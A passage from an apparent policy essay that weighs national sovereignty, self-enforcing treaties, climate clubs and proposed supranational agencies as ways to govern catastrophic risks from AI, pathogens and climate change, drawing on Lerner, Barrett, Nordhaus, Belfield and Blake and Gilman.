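| Preventing the escape of an engineered pathogen or the release of a dangerous open-weight model | No. One failure can harm everyone |

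The comparison with American states also assumes that people survive a failed experiment and can undo it. A parliament can repeal a bad rule about chatbots, but it can't recall a pathogen or model weights once they have been released. In September 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the UN Security Council that AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He thought governments should plan for this even if it is unlikely.

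Lerner could reply that a global body can also make an irreversible mistake, and that its mistake would apply everywhere. This is a good reason not to let such a body impose a single rule on all countries, but a weaker reason to oppose a minimum standard that states are free to exceed.

### Accountability and its limits

Lerner thinks governments act more decisively when voters know whom to blame. He finds "global governance" so vague that nobody can tell whose votes count or how to remove the people in charge. Like the political scientist Jeremy Rabkin, he holds that a vote means little until people agree on who belongs to the voting group. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl had related doubts about international bodies. Lerner is especially wary of writers who, frustrated with slow climate policy, have called for "good authoritarianism".

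Lerner's main example is the Manhattan Project, which quickly turned a theoretical possibility into a working bomb. It is a poor example of accountability to voters, because the public and most of Congress did not know it existed. It also created one of the catastrophic risks that Lerner wants governments to manage. His asteroid example is better. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring NASA to catalogue objects that might hit the Earth, and it was spending about $40 million a year on the work when Lerner wrote. American taxpayers fund this work, which benefits everyone.

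Asteroid detection is an easy case because what protects Americans also protects everyone else. When their interests differ, a government's accountability to its own voters gives foreigners no say. A government may serve its own residents by refusing to pay for emission cuts that would mostly help people abroad. Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated. These governments were mostly democracies doing what their voters wanted. Making them more accountable to those voters would not have helped the people who went without vaccines, and might have left them worse off.

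### Rivalry and the danger of a global sovereign

Lerner regards national pride as a resource. In a 1962 speech defending the plan to land on the moon, President Kennedy said the United States intended to be first, and competition with the Soviet Union helped secure funding for the rockets. Lerner doubts that an appeal to humanity would have done the same, and in the case of the moon landing he is probably right.

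Rivalry speeds up whatever the rivals are competing to do, which is good if they are racing to develop a vaccine. In AI, they are usually racing to build a more capable model, and careful testing slows them down. This is why five competing states could be as dangerous as 190 careful ones in the earlier calculation. Lerner's argument would apply better to AI if countries competed to make models safe, but a country gets less military or commercial advantage from making models safe than from making them more capable.

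His last argument is about power rather than competence. A body that enforced a rule worldwide would need its own forces or command over national ones. Its staff would have ordinary human faults, and a mission to save humanity might make them more willing to mistreat people who disagreed. New technology could also give them unusually powerful tools of control. People can sometimes flee a tyrannical state, and other states can oppose it, but a global tyranny would leave nowhere to flee and no other state to oppose it. Bostrom starts from similar dangers but reaches the opposite conclusion.

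Lerner says this fear should be weighed along with the other catastrophic risks but not overstated, which seems about right. The fear is a serious objection to a world government with police and mass surveillance, but a much weaker one to a body that only checks how companies screen DNA orders. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades without gaining anything close to the power to govern.

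### Police, courts, taxes and loyalty

Lerner's article briefly makes a stronger practical argument. He doubts that scientists would obey a voluntary code when breaking it could bring them money and fame. He thinks an authority could stop dangerous research only if it had the enforcement arms of states or if states surrendered sovereignty to it. At present, only states have the means to enforce rules. The UN has no standing army or police force and depends on its members for peacekeepers and money. The EU can impose fines, but national authorities have to collect them if a company refuses to pay, and its budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income.

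People also feel a loyalty to their states that they do not feel to international bodies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people closed their shops and stayed home because their own governments told them to, and many lived on payments funded by taxes and public borrowing. Lerner notes that even Albert Einstein, who campaigned for world government and called himself immune to nationalist bias, was deeply attached to the Jewish people and to Israel.

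All this is a good reason to leave enforcement with states, but a weaker reason to leave the decisions with them. National courts and officials in the EU routinely apply laws that their governments voted against. A supranational body for AI or biotechnology could work the same way if states were willing to carry out its decisions. Even a state with an excellent police force may also choose not to use it against a profitable domestic company.

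Lerner later recommends voluntary guidelines for AI, modelled on those that biologists drew up for genetic engineering in California in 1975. This recommendation is in tension with his doubts about voluntary codes. He argues that computer scientists might accept guidelines to avoid harsher laws, but this works only if they believe that a government is ready to pass such laws.

### Protection for weaker states

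More than eighty former colonies have gained independence since 1945, and for many of them sovereignty is mainly a protection against stronger countries. The UN Charter gives all members equal legal status, so a small state can refuse foreign inspectors, standards or troops it has not agreed to. If authority moved to a body above the state, the countries with the most money and expertise would probably dominate that body.

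Several governments made versions of this argument at the Security Council's debate on AI on 24 September 2025. Yemen's vice president called AI an issue of sovereignty and "the dignity of peoples", and warned that foreign control of it could destabilise a fragile country. Pakistan's defence minister feared new forms of dependency and said that AI must not become a tool of coercion. Russia objected that Western states have too many seats on the Council and that a small group of countries was using exclusive summits to decide what counts as responsible use. Russia is poorly placed to speak for weaker states, since it has a veto on the Council and invaded Ukraine in 2022, but its complaint about exclusion is not unreasonable.

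Most of these governments wanted to address the problem together with other countries. Pakistan asked for AI governance based in the UN, with a voice for developing countries. Fiji's prime minister wanted the Council to consider a global system of governance created through an intergovernmental process. Two months later India, another former colony, went further. Bhaumik reports in *PM Modi goes against Donald Trump's stand, seeks global governance for AI* that Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked the G20 for a "global compact on AI" with human oversight and a ban on certain uses. These governments seem to want common rules that they help to write and can refuse.

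Sovereignty also protects governments, but not always the people they govern. Myanmar used its sovereign control of its borders to keep out UN investigators examining the army's treatment of the Rohingya.

### The American rejection of global control

The United States made the most prominent recent case for national authority in the same debate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the United Nations meeting that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and global governance over AI. He said a flourishing future depended on citizens, statesmen and "the independence and sovereignty of nations", not on bureaucratic management. Like Lerner, he warned that centralisation could lead to tyranny.

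Lerner takes existential threats seriously and argues that states would handle them better, whereas Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that stand in the way of progress. If Kratsios is right that the risk is slight, the world loses little by having no common authority over it. But his speech does not explain how a country could protect itself from another country's mistake if he is wrong. Axios (2025) pointed out that the United States might stay outside any global agreement on dealing with future AI disasters.

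The policy has since hardened. In February 2026, Kratsios argued that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Washington had since pressed other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The Carolina Principles, agreed that month, took a similar position.

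Kratsios also offered foreign countries what he called "real AI sovereignty", meaning control over their own data, models and policies. He thinks no country can realistically build everything itself, and proposes that other countries buy American technology and develop their own companies alongside it. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American firms and the infrastructure they sell.

This is only partly true while the United States controls exports of the chips and, under its November 2026 rule, can restrict which customers a Malaysian data centre serves. The American position protects the United States from any higher authority but does little to protect Malaysia from American control. An international body in which a country like Malaysia had a vote might threaten its independence less than reliance on a supplier whose rules it has no vote on.

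### Whether states have the capacity

Leaving authority with states makes sense only if they can use it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) tested this for 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Ethiopia, by grading each on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August 2026. The table gives the share of countries with "relatively stable arrangements" for nine of the indicators.

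| Capacity | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and recovery | About 40% |
| Safety audits and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Less than 40% |
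| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Less than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling how companies deploy AI | About a fifth |

Most of the 24 countries in the sample are better at writing rules than at finding out whether a company has followed them, and all but about five would probably struggle to restrict or withdraw a dangerous system. The 13 high-income countries did better overall than the other 11. This weakens the argument that sovereignty protects weaker states, since a poor country may have full legal authority over AI but little ability to exercise it.

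Many of the study's indicators record whether a document, such as a national AI strategy, or an office exists rather than whether it works, which probably inflates the scores for institutions. The study may also miss technical abilities that governments keep secret. Its writers came from Chinese institutions, and its call for more international coordination matches Chinese policy. For the most capable models, the average matters less than the performance of the United States and China, where companies develop most of them.

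An international body would not necessarily do better than countries with weak capacity, because it would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists. But it could spare countries some duplicated work, and the World Internet Conference recommends joint testing and shared evaluation tools for this purpose. The low scores for reporting incidents and sharing information are a particular problem for Lerner's argument, because countries can serve as laboratories for one another only if they find out when an experiment fails and tell the others.

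## The case for agreements between sovereign states

Governments could promise to report failed experiments to one another without letting any outside body overrule them. They could make bigger promises in the same way, such as to cut emissions or limit the training of dangerous AI models. These would be contracts in Krasner's sense, with each state's promise depending on the others'. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when such agreements hold, and their results are less encouraging than the large number of existing treaties might suggest.

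The main difficulty is that nobody can force a sovereign state to join a treaty, and usually nobody can force it to keep one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett built an influential theory of environmental treaties around the lack of any third party to enforce them. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each party gains by keeping it, given what the others do.

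### Why a treaty among a hundred states stops at four

Suppose that 100 identical states each decide whether to cut their emissions. Cutting costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. Each cut produces a total benefit of 300 but leaves the state that makes it 7 worse off. If each state decides alone, none of them cuts.

Suppose some states sign a treaty, and the members cut only if doing so leaves them better off as a group. Three members would each receive 9 and pay 10, so they would not cut. Four members would each receive 12 and pay 10, for a net gain of 2. If one left, the other three would stop cutting and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2, so all four stay.

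A fifth state would do better to stay out. As an outsider, it gains 12 from the four members' cuts. If it joined, it would receive 15 from the five members' cuts but lose 10 by making its own, for a net gain of 5. The treaty therefore stops at four members, who gain 2 each, while the 96 outsiders gain 12 each. If all 100 states cut, each would gain 290.

This treaty's only punishment for leaving is that the remaining members do less. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* points out that this also punishes the coalition itself. The threat is believable when one of four members leaves, because the other three would lose by continuing to cut. It isn't believable in a coalition of five or fifty, because the remaining members would still gain from cutting.

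The total number of states does not affect this result. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives an example equivalent to a cost of 5 and a benefit of 2, in which the stable treaty has three members whether the world contains three countries or 200. But the benefit from each cut matters a great deal. The table keeps the cost at 10 and the number of states at 100.

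| Benefit to every state from one state's cut | Gain to each state if all 100 cut | Members of the stable treaty | Share of the possible world gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1 | 91 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 17 | 17% |
| 3 | 290 | 4 | 4% |
| 9 | 890 | 2 | 2% |

In this model, nearly all states join a treaty when there is little to gain from it, and almost none join when there is a lot to gain. This is a good reason not to judge a treaty by its number of signatures.

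The model is very simple, and real countries are not identical. A large country keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts, so it may act when a small one would not. Karp and Simon (2012) observe in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the consensus about small coalitions rests on particular numerical examples. They find that stable coalitions can be large under other assumptions about costs. The figure of four is therefore not a forecast, but countries are still tempted to stay out and benefit from others' efforts.

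### Penalties and who would impose them

A penalty for staying out can give every state a reason to join. Without one, joining leaves a state 7 worse off however many others have joined, because it pays 10 and gets back 3 from its own cut. If every outsider faced a penalty of 8, a state would do better by joining, whether the treaty had four members or 99. All 100 states would therefore join, and none would pay the penalty.

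No world government can penalize countries that stay out of a treaty, so its members would have to do it themselves, most likely by restricting trade. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains that the restrictions must be severe and credible. But severe restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe the threat. He also asks who has the right to decide what a country should do and how harshly to punish it for refusing. Countries that think the treaty is unfair may retaliate, which could start a trade war.

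A small group of members would also struggle to make the penalty large enough. Suppose each member's tariffs cost an outsider 0.1. Four members could impose a penalty of only 0.4, and an outsider would gain by joining only if at least 71 other states had joined. If outsiders retaliated with equal tariffs, a new member would escape the members' tariffs but face the outsiders', and the threshold would rise to 85. Barrett and Dannenberg call such a threshold a tipping point. Members have reason to leave when membership is below it, and outsiders have reason to join when membership is above it.

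One solution is to write the treaty so that it takes effect only once membership has passed the tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a laboratory game in which players voted on whether to make trade depend on contributions to a public good. When a single player could trigger the link, groups tried it more often than when it needed a large enough majority, but they were less likely to succeed and did worse overall. This is modest evidence, since the players were not governments. However, the treaty that protects the ozone layer has a similar design, including a ban on trade in the relevant chemicals with countries outside it.

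Trade treaties are easier to enforce because a country can directly punish another that breaks the rules. Barrett describes how the United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002 and lost a case over them at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU prepared to retaliate against politically sensitive products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the tariffs before the retaliation began. The system has since weakened because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear new cases since 2019.

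The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a much less effective penalty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But each country had to consent to its own limit for the next period, so it could insist on one high enough to cancel the penalty.

Barrett concludes that a climate treaty must attract broad participation, get its members to comply and require deep cuts at the same time. Negotiators can easily achieve one or two of these by giving up the third. For example, if a treaty includes a strict penalty, governments may demand weaker targets to avoid ever incurring it.

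### Asteroids, vaccines and smallpox

Some shared problems need no penalties. In Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, Barrett imagines that a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years. One successful project would deflect it, and a large country would gain so much from survival that it would pay for all of it if it had to. Lerner's case for national action is strongest for problems like this.

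National action fails when the countries able to pay have little to gain. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) contrasts polio with tropical diseases. The United States alone gained more from a polio vaccine than it cost to develop. No rich country has the same incentive to develop a vaccine for a disease found only in poor countries, so somebody has to organise shared funding.

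Weakest-link problems can be solved only if every country takes part. Suppose eradicating a disease costs each of 100 states 10 units and brings each a benefit of 30, but only if all of them do their share. A state that drops out saves 10 and loses 30, so it has no incentive to do so. It might still hold back if it doubted that the others would do their share, and a state with no working government might be unable to do its own. The other 99 would gain by paying that state's share, so an agreement should rely more on funding and reassurance than on threats.

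Smallpox was killing more than a million people a year when the eradication campaign began, almost all of them in poor countries, but rich countries also gained from eradication because they could stop vaccinating. The last naturally spread case was in Somalia in 1977. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett guesses in *Resources* that eradication would probably fail if the world attempted it today.

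Laboratory safety is harder to achieve than smallpox eradication, because a careless country may suffer no consequences for decades. Suppose that an escaped pathogen would cost each of 190 states 1,000 units, and that one country's laboratories have a 0.1% chance of causing an escape each year. The expected loss is 1 unit a year for that country and 190 for the world. If removing the risk costs 20 units a year, the country will not pay for it itself, but the others could do so cheaply. For biotechnology, an agreement to fund safer laboratories and DNA screening in poorer countries therefore seems more promising than one that relies on penalties. Such funding would not stop a government that wanted to hide a weapons programme.

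### Climate clubs and Europe's carbon levy

William Nordhaus, an economist who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, thinks penalties could get countries to control emissions. Countries now join climate agreements voluntarily and face no penalty for staying out. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Spring 2021 Bulletin*, he put the average carbon price across countries at a little under $2 a tonne in 2019 and said the world was doing "virtually nothing" to control emissions.

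Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff would apply however cleanly the goods were made, because its purpose is to make countries join. In his simulations, coalitions without trade penalties were stable only if they cut emissions very little, while small penalties could produce a large coalition with deep cuts.

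The penalty for staying out of an agreement has to grow with what the agreement demands of its members. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10% on non-members. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent induced nearly every region to join. At $100, many regions chose to pay even a 10% tariff rather than join.

These results depend on the assumption that all countries agree in advance not to retaliate against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this assumption critical, but they doubt that anyone would believe such a promise. A country hit by a tariff usually has reason to respond with its own, and the prospect of a response normally stops countries from imposing tariffs.

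The nearest real case is the EU's carbon border levy, officially the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. Importers only had to report emissions until the end of 2025, and the charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026. But importers cannot buy the certificates that cover it until February 2027, so at the end of 2026 none has yet paid what it owes. The EU is phasing in the levy until 2034 while it withdraws free emission permits from its own factories.

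The levy charges foreign producers roughly what European ones pay. Once it applies in full, an importer would owe €150 on a tonne of steel whose production caused two tonnes of emissions, if the European carbon price were €75 per tonne of emissions. If the country of origin had charged €25 per tonne of emissions, the importer would owe only €100. Foreign governments therefore have a reason to introduce carbon prices of their own and keep the revenue. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and the levy was probably one of several reasons.

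Europe's carbon border tax applies to the carbon in particular goods, whereas a climate club would penalize countries for refusing to join. A steelmaker that sells a tenth of its output to Europe can send its cleanest tenth there and change nothing else. A tax on a few traded goods also barely affects most emissions, which come from power stations, vehicles and buildings that serve a country's own population.

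*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that even well-designed border taxes on carbon would deliver only 3.4% of what an ideal worldwide carbon price could achieve, while a club like Nordhaus's could achieve 33–68%. The range is wide and comes from a model of trade rather than from experience. Still, the gap between the two policies is large enough that the EU's levy is better seen as protection for its own climate policy than as a way to govern other countries' emissions.

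### Several partial agreements instead of one

The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor doubt that a single comprehensive treaty is the right goal. They use the term "regime complex" for a loose set of agreements and institutions that deal with parts of the same problem, with no overall hierarchy. Climate policy already works this way, through UN treaties, development banks, trade rules, city networks and deals between small groups of countries.

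Keohane and Victor argue that a patchwork of separate climate agreements can do better than a single treaty when governments disagree about what they want and nobody is sure what will work. Countries that are ready can act without waiting for the rest. Governments can revise one agreement without reopening all the others, and early successes may build enough trust for deeper emissions cuts. Keohane and Victor don't claim that partial efforts would solve the climate problem on their own.

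Barrett reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. The Kyoto Protocol put six kinds of greenhouse gas under one limit, which in theory let countries make the cheapest cuts first. But a combined treaty is only as enforceable as its weakest part. He recommends separate, linked agreements for different gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it best. For instance, a trade ban may work well for a few industrial gases that a small number of companies make, but not for carbon dioxide, which nearly every business emits.

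The chapter in International Task Force on Global Public Goods also suggests agreements on technology. Once enough countries adopt a new standard, others may find it cheaper to follow. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of a treaty that set a new standard for oil tankers. The standard spread partly because coastal states could keep tankers that did not meet it out of their ports. As more ports required the standard, shipowners had less to gain by ignoring it.

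The main danger of a patchwork of agreements is that governments settle the easy parts and leave the hard ones unresolved. A powerful state can also choose whichever forum suits it best. Gaps are more dangerous in rules on laboratory safety than in rules on emissions.

### What a bargain over AI would require

The number of states is less of an obstacle for AI, because the most important bargain would be between the United States and China. Suppose that a state that holds back a dangerous kind of model gives up benefits worth 10, and that its restraint gives both states added safety worth 6. A state that holds back alone loses 4, but if both do so, each gains 2. If either breaks the agreement, the other can break it too. Under certain conditions, severe punishments can always be credible in two-party agreements of this kind, according to Barrett's chapter in International Task Force on Global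 Public Goods.

In practice, one of those conditions is the speed of detection. While its cheating goes unnoticed, a state gets 6 instead of the 2 it would get by keeping the deal. Once the other state responds, both get nothing. If each side checks every month and the relationship lasts for years, a state loses more by cheating than it gains. If a few months of secret work could give one side a permanent lead, the other side's response would come too late. The American steel tariffs lasted about 21 months before the threat of retaliation ended them, which would be far too slow for AI.

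An inspection agency could expose cheating sooner. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Member states would promise to apply common safety standards to the largest training runs. Companies would assess the risks before training, protect the model's weights from theft and submit the model for independent testing. The agency would also promote research and wider access to AI.

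The agency would begin by checking whether companies had published what they promised. Later it could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which would show whether the chips were being used for undeclared training without revealing what they were computing. Inspectors might eventually visit the biggest data centres. A leading state would join to make sure its rivals were not gaining an advantage by ignoring safety, and its companies would prefer one set of tests to a dozen. But Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. An agency without China could not reassure the United States about its main competitor.

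The second proposal in the paper, a non-proliferation bargain called the Secure Chips Agreement, adds a penalty. Countries that make advanced chips or the equipment for them would promise not to export large quantities of the chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. They would track the chips in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies, and check it with random audits. They could also estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Importing countries would join to get the chips, and exporting countries to stop others from becoming havens for unsafe AI development.

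This penalty meets Barrett's tests better than most tariffs do. It is severe, because chips go out of date quickly and a country without new ones falls behind. Only a few countries need to impose it. Its credibility is less certain, because the exporters lose sales, and the American government had already relaxed its stance on selling some chips to China by January 2026. It would also put much less pressure on the United States than on other countries, because American companies design most of the chips.

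The United States would have to open its data centres to inspectors in return for access to other countries' data centres. An administration that wants no new oversight bodies is unlikely to accept that soon. China also has objections. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese institutions, describes export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation, and argues for a framework centred on the UN instead.

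The third proposal is a framework convention, a treaty that sets out goals and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would start with a protocol on safety. States would promise not to allow any AI system on their territory that poses an unacceptable risk to the world. The rules would depend on the level of risk:

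| Global risk from the AI system | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Licences issued nationally, under common standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until adequate safeguards exist |

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a scientific commission to assess the risks, a political council that would set the thresholds and could apply sanctions, and an agency to monitor whether states comply. They argue that states would join because they all want to avoid a catastrophe and would share in the benefits of AI. But they admit that they have not worked out how to get states to join institutions that limit their own AI development, or how to verify and enforce the limits.

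That problem is central to Barrett's theory, and choosing a framework convention postpones it. Almost every country belongs to the UN's 1992 climate convention and, as Barrett noted in 2008, all of them comply with it, because it does not require anyone to cut emissions. An AI convention could probably attract as many signatures. The hard part would be the protocol, especially the rule that only a joint laboratory may build some of the most valuable systems. The countries with the most advanced companies would give up the most under that rule.

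### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and many critics think AI is too different from nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and summarises the objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, and experts disagree about its dangers. Inspectors can count warheads or measure uranium, but they can't easily find copied software.

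Belfield replies that a trained model may be intangible, but the data centres and chips used to train it are physical. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good covered by nuclear export rules has between six and 59 manufacturers. The most advanced AI chips also make up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could leave ordinary computing unaffected.

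This reply works well for the training of leading models but doesn't help with open-weight models that are already public. Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much less attractive if developers found ways to train powerful models with far fewer chips or across many scattered sites.

Hatz defends the comparison differently, arguing that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because people can also learn from failures. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more successful, according to the same study, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both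 wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

The United States and China have not reached that point with AI. Each still has reason to hope it can win the race, and neither is sure how much it would lose if the race went badly. A deal on chips that left American companies ahead and subjected Chinese ones to inspection would probably look to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to the Soviet Union.

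## The case for moving authority above the state

A treaty can fail because one important country refuses to sign it. Some writers conclude that, for a few dangers, no country should be able to refuse. Some propose only agencies that could overrule governments on a single subject. Others want a world parliament, or even a worldwide capacity to stop any person or state from using a technology that could destroy civilisation.

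### Agencies for single problems

Jonathan Blake, a political scientist, and Nils Gilman, a historian, propose single-subject agencies in *Children of a Modest Star* (2024). Both work at the Berggruen Institute, a private research institution in Los Angeles. They call climate change and pandemics "planetary" problems because the physical and biological processes behind them cross borders. They think the UN system handles such problems badly because its agencies answer to member states, each with its own interests.

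Advocates of moving authority above the state also argue that the nation-state is too recent to treat as permanent. Blake and Gilman, in *Governing In The Planetary Age*, note that in the 1940s up to half the world's population lived in colonies, protectorates and other territories that were not nation-states. The UN had 57 members in 1947, and the designers of its assembly hall allowed for 70. It now has 193. This is good evidence that political forms can change within a lifetime. But governments that won their sovereignty recently may be especially reluctant to give any of it up.

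Blake and Gilman divide the work of governing by subsidiarity, the principle that a task belongs at the smallest scale able to perform it. People usually cite this principle to keep power local, but Blake and Gilman also use it to move power upwards, arguing that the climate can't be governed at any scale smaller than the whole planet. Under their arrangement, which they call planetary subsidiarity, planetary institutions would keep the Earth habitable, national governments would handle economic development and redistribution, and local governments would adapt policies to local conditions. Separate planetary agencies would handle the climate, pandemics, biodiversity and perhaps dangerous technologies, without a world government.

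In *The Third Great Decentering*, Gardels quotes the book's two main examples. A Planetary Atmospheric Steward would set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. National governments would decide how to deal with the economic consequences, and local governments would work out the details. A Planetary Pandemic Agency would monitor places where people and animals mix, try to stop diseases from spreading to humans, and order governments to activate their emergency plans.

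### Applying the test to pathogen surveillance

Blake and Gilman give pathogen surveillance to the planetary agency, but the work has several parts, and their own test puts some of them elsewhere:

| Part of the work | Smallest scale that could probably do it well |
|---|---|
| Taking samples from sewage, farms and clinics | A city or region |
| Running laboratories that identify the pathogens | A national government, or several small ones together |
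| Setting common standards and comparing results across countries | A worldwide body, which could be intergovernmental |
| Getting a government to reveal an outbreak it wants to hide | A worldwide body, perhaps with power over that government |

Only the last part might need authority above the state. Weisz Argomedo (2024), in *SWJ El Centro Book Review*, describes the pandemic agency as an answer to the WHO's limited ability to monitor outbreaks and enforce its rules. The WHO already requires governments to report dangerous outbreaks, but a government that expects travel bans may delay its report.

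Suppose reporting an outbreak early costs a country 50 units in lost trade and tourism, but saves its own people 20 and everyone else 1,000. The country loses 30 by reporting. An agency with its own access to samples could report the outbreak without the government's consent. Alternatively, other countries could promise to pay 40 for an early report, which would leave both sides better off. Both solutions need a worldwide body, but only the first needs one that can overrule a government. Blake and Gilman argue well that some tasks are planetary in scale, but less convincingly that these tasks need binding authority.

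Voluntary sharing of virus samples has worked fairly well for influenza. Laboratories in more than a hundred countries exchange them through a WHO network that dates from 1952. The network's best-known failure came in 2007, when Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. A guaranteed share of the vaccines might have solved that problem, but it would do much less to persuade a government to admit that a pathogen had escaped from a secret weapons laboratory. An agency with powers of its own would help most in a case like that.

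Subsidiarity also leaves open who decides that a smaller body has failed. Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, calls the term vague and contested, and defines the principle as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local unit. If the planetary agency could declare that a national government had failed, the presumption would do little to protect that government. An independent court would have to decide, and it would then hold a good deal of power too.

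### The missing step

Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre in California, compares the proposal to a business plan in the cartoon *South Park*: collect underpants, then a question mark, then profit. Blake and Gilman move from the failures of nation-states to the benefits of planetary institutions, but in Trembath's view they leave out how to find trustworthy people to run them and how to keep those people under democratic control.

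In a review for City Journal, Trembath predicts that the people most eager for the jobs would be secretive epidemiologists and scientists who oppose economic growth. Gilman thinks COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory. Trembath argues that, if it did, an international network of experts pursued the risky research and then misled the public about it, and a pandemic agency would have to recruit from the same profession.

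Trembath also thinks national governments have done better than Blake and Gilman allow. Governments helped companies produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year, and rich countries' emissions are falling even when emissions from making the goods they import are included. When countries adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, leaving each to set its own target, modellers expected 3.1–5.2°C of warming by the end of the century. By 2024, when Trembath wrote, the range had fallen to 2.1–3.4°C. These are real achievements, but they don't settle the argument, because the vaccines reduced the harm from a pandemic that nobody had prevented, and even the lower end of the new warming range is above the Paris goal of staying well below 2°C.

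*Roundtable XXVI-24* (Sluga, Dalby and colleagues, 2025) contains a wider range of opinions. Stefanie Fishel, who studies international relations, welcomes both agencies because they would have the enforcement powers that existing bodies lack. Simon Dalby, who studies environmental security, is sympathetic but thinks the agencies cannot be effective until someone confronts the question of sovereignty. He also notes that the book contains almost nothing about national security, which governments often put first. Sabine Selchow, the most critical, points to questions that Blake and Gilman themselves leave open, such as what would happen if governments refused to obey (a friend of theirs asked, "Where are the guns?"), who would pay for the agencies and who would appoint their staff.

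Blake and Gilman reply that they meant to open a conversation, and they invite critics to suggest other institutions. On security, they answer that "you cannot deter a virus". This is true, but the agency would give its orders to governments. If it told China to close its coal plants, it would be dealing with a nuclear-armed state that could resist.

In *The New Order of Planetary Governance* (Gilman, Schulz-Forberg and Quilligan, 2025), Gilman expects the agencies to come about after a crisis frightens governments into giving up "narrow slices of sovereignty". He cites the IAEA as a precedent. On his account, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 persuaded Washington and Moscow to let the IAEA inspect nuclear facilities in every member country at any time.

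The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 introduced the duty to accept inspections of all nuclear material, but only for countries without nuclear weapons. The two superpowers got other countries to give up some sovereignty while keeping nearly all of their own. A crisis involving AI could easily lead to a similar bargain, with strict rules for everyone except the leading developers.

To address the worry about democratic control, Gilman would let a reformed UN General Assembly override a planetary agency. Each country would have votes in proportion to the square root of its population, and an override would need a supermajority of between 55% and two-thirds. Gilman says that China and India would each have about 800 votes to one for Vanuatu, a Pacific state of roughly 330,000 people. The formula gives them about 65 each, so it would favour small countries much more than he suggests.

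The override is also weaker than it sounds, because with a 60% threshold an agency's decision would stand even if countries with 59% of the votes opposed it. The override would at least make the agency answer to someone outside it, which is part of what Trembath asks for, but the votes would belong to governments, many of them unelected.

Gardels, who co-founded the institute where Blake and Gilman work, thinks the agencies would also need a worldview that most people share, their consent, and a way to hold officials to account. He admits that a shared worldview would be hard to achieve, because climate and pandemics are among the subjects people disagree about most bitterly. In *Rethinking Global Governance with the Planetary Compendium*, Blake and Schulz-Forberg (2026) consider citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study and deliberate on a question. Blake thinks these assemblies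 can produce fair and less polarised decisions, but that an emergency still needs an executive that can act quickly.

### A say for everyone affected

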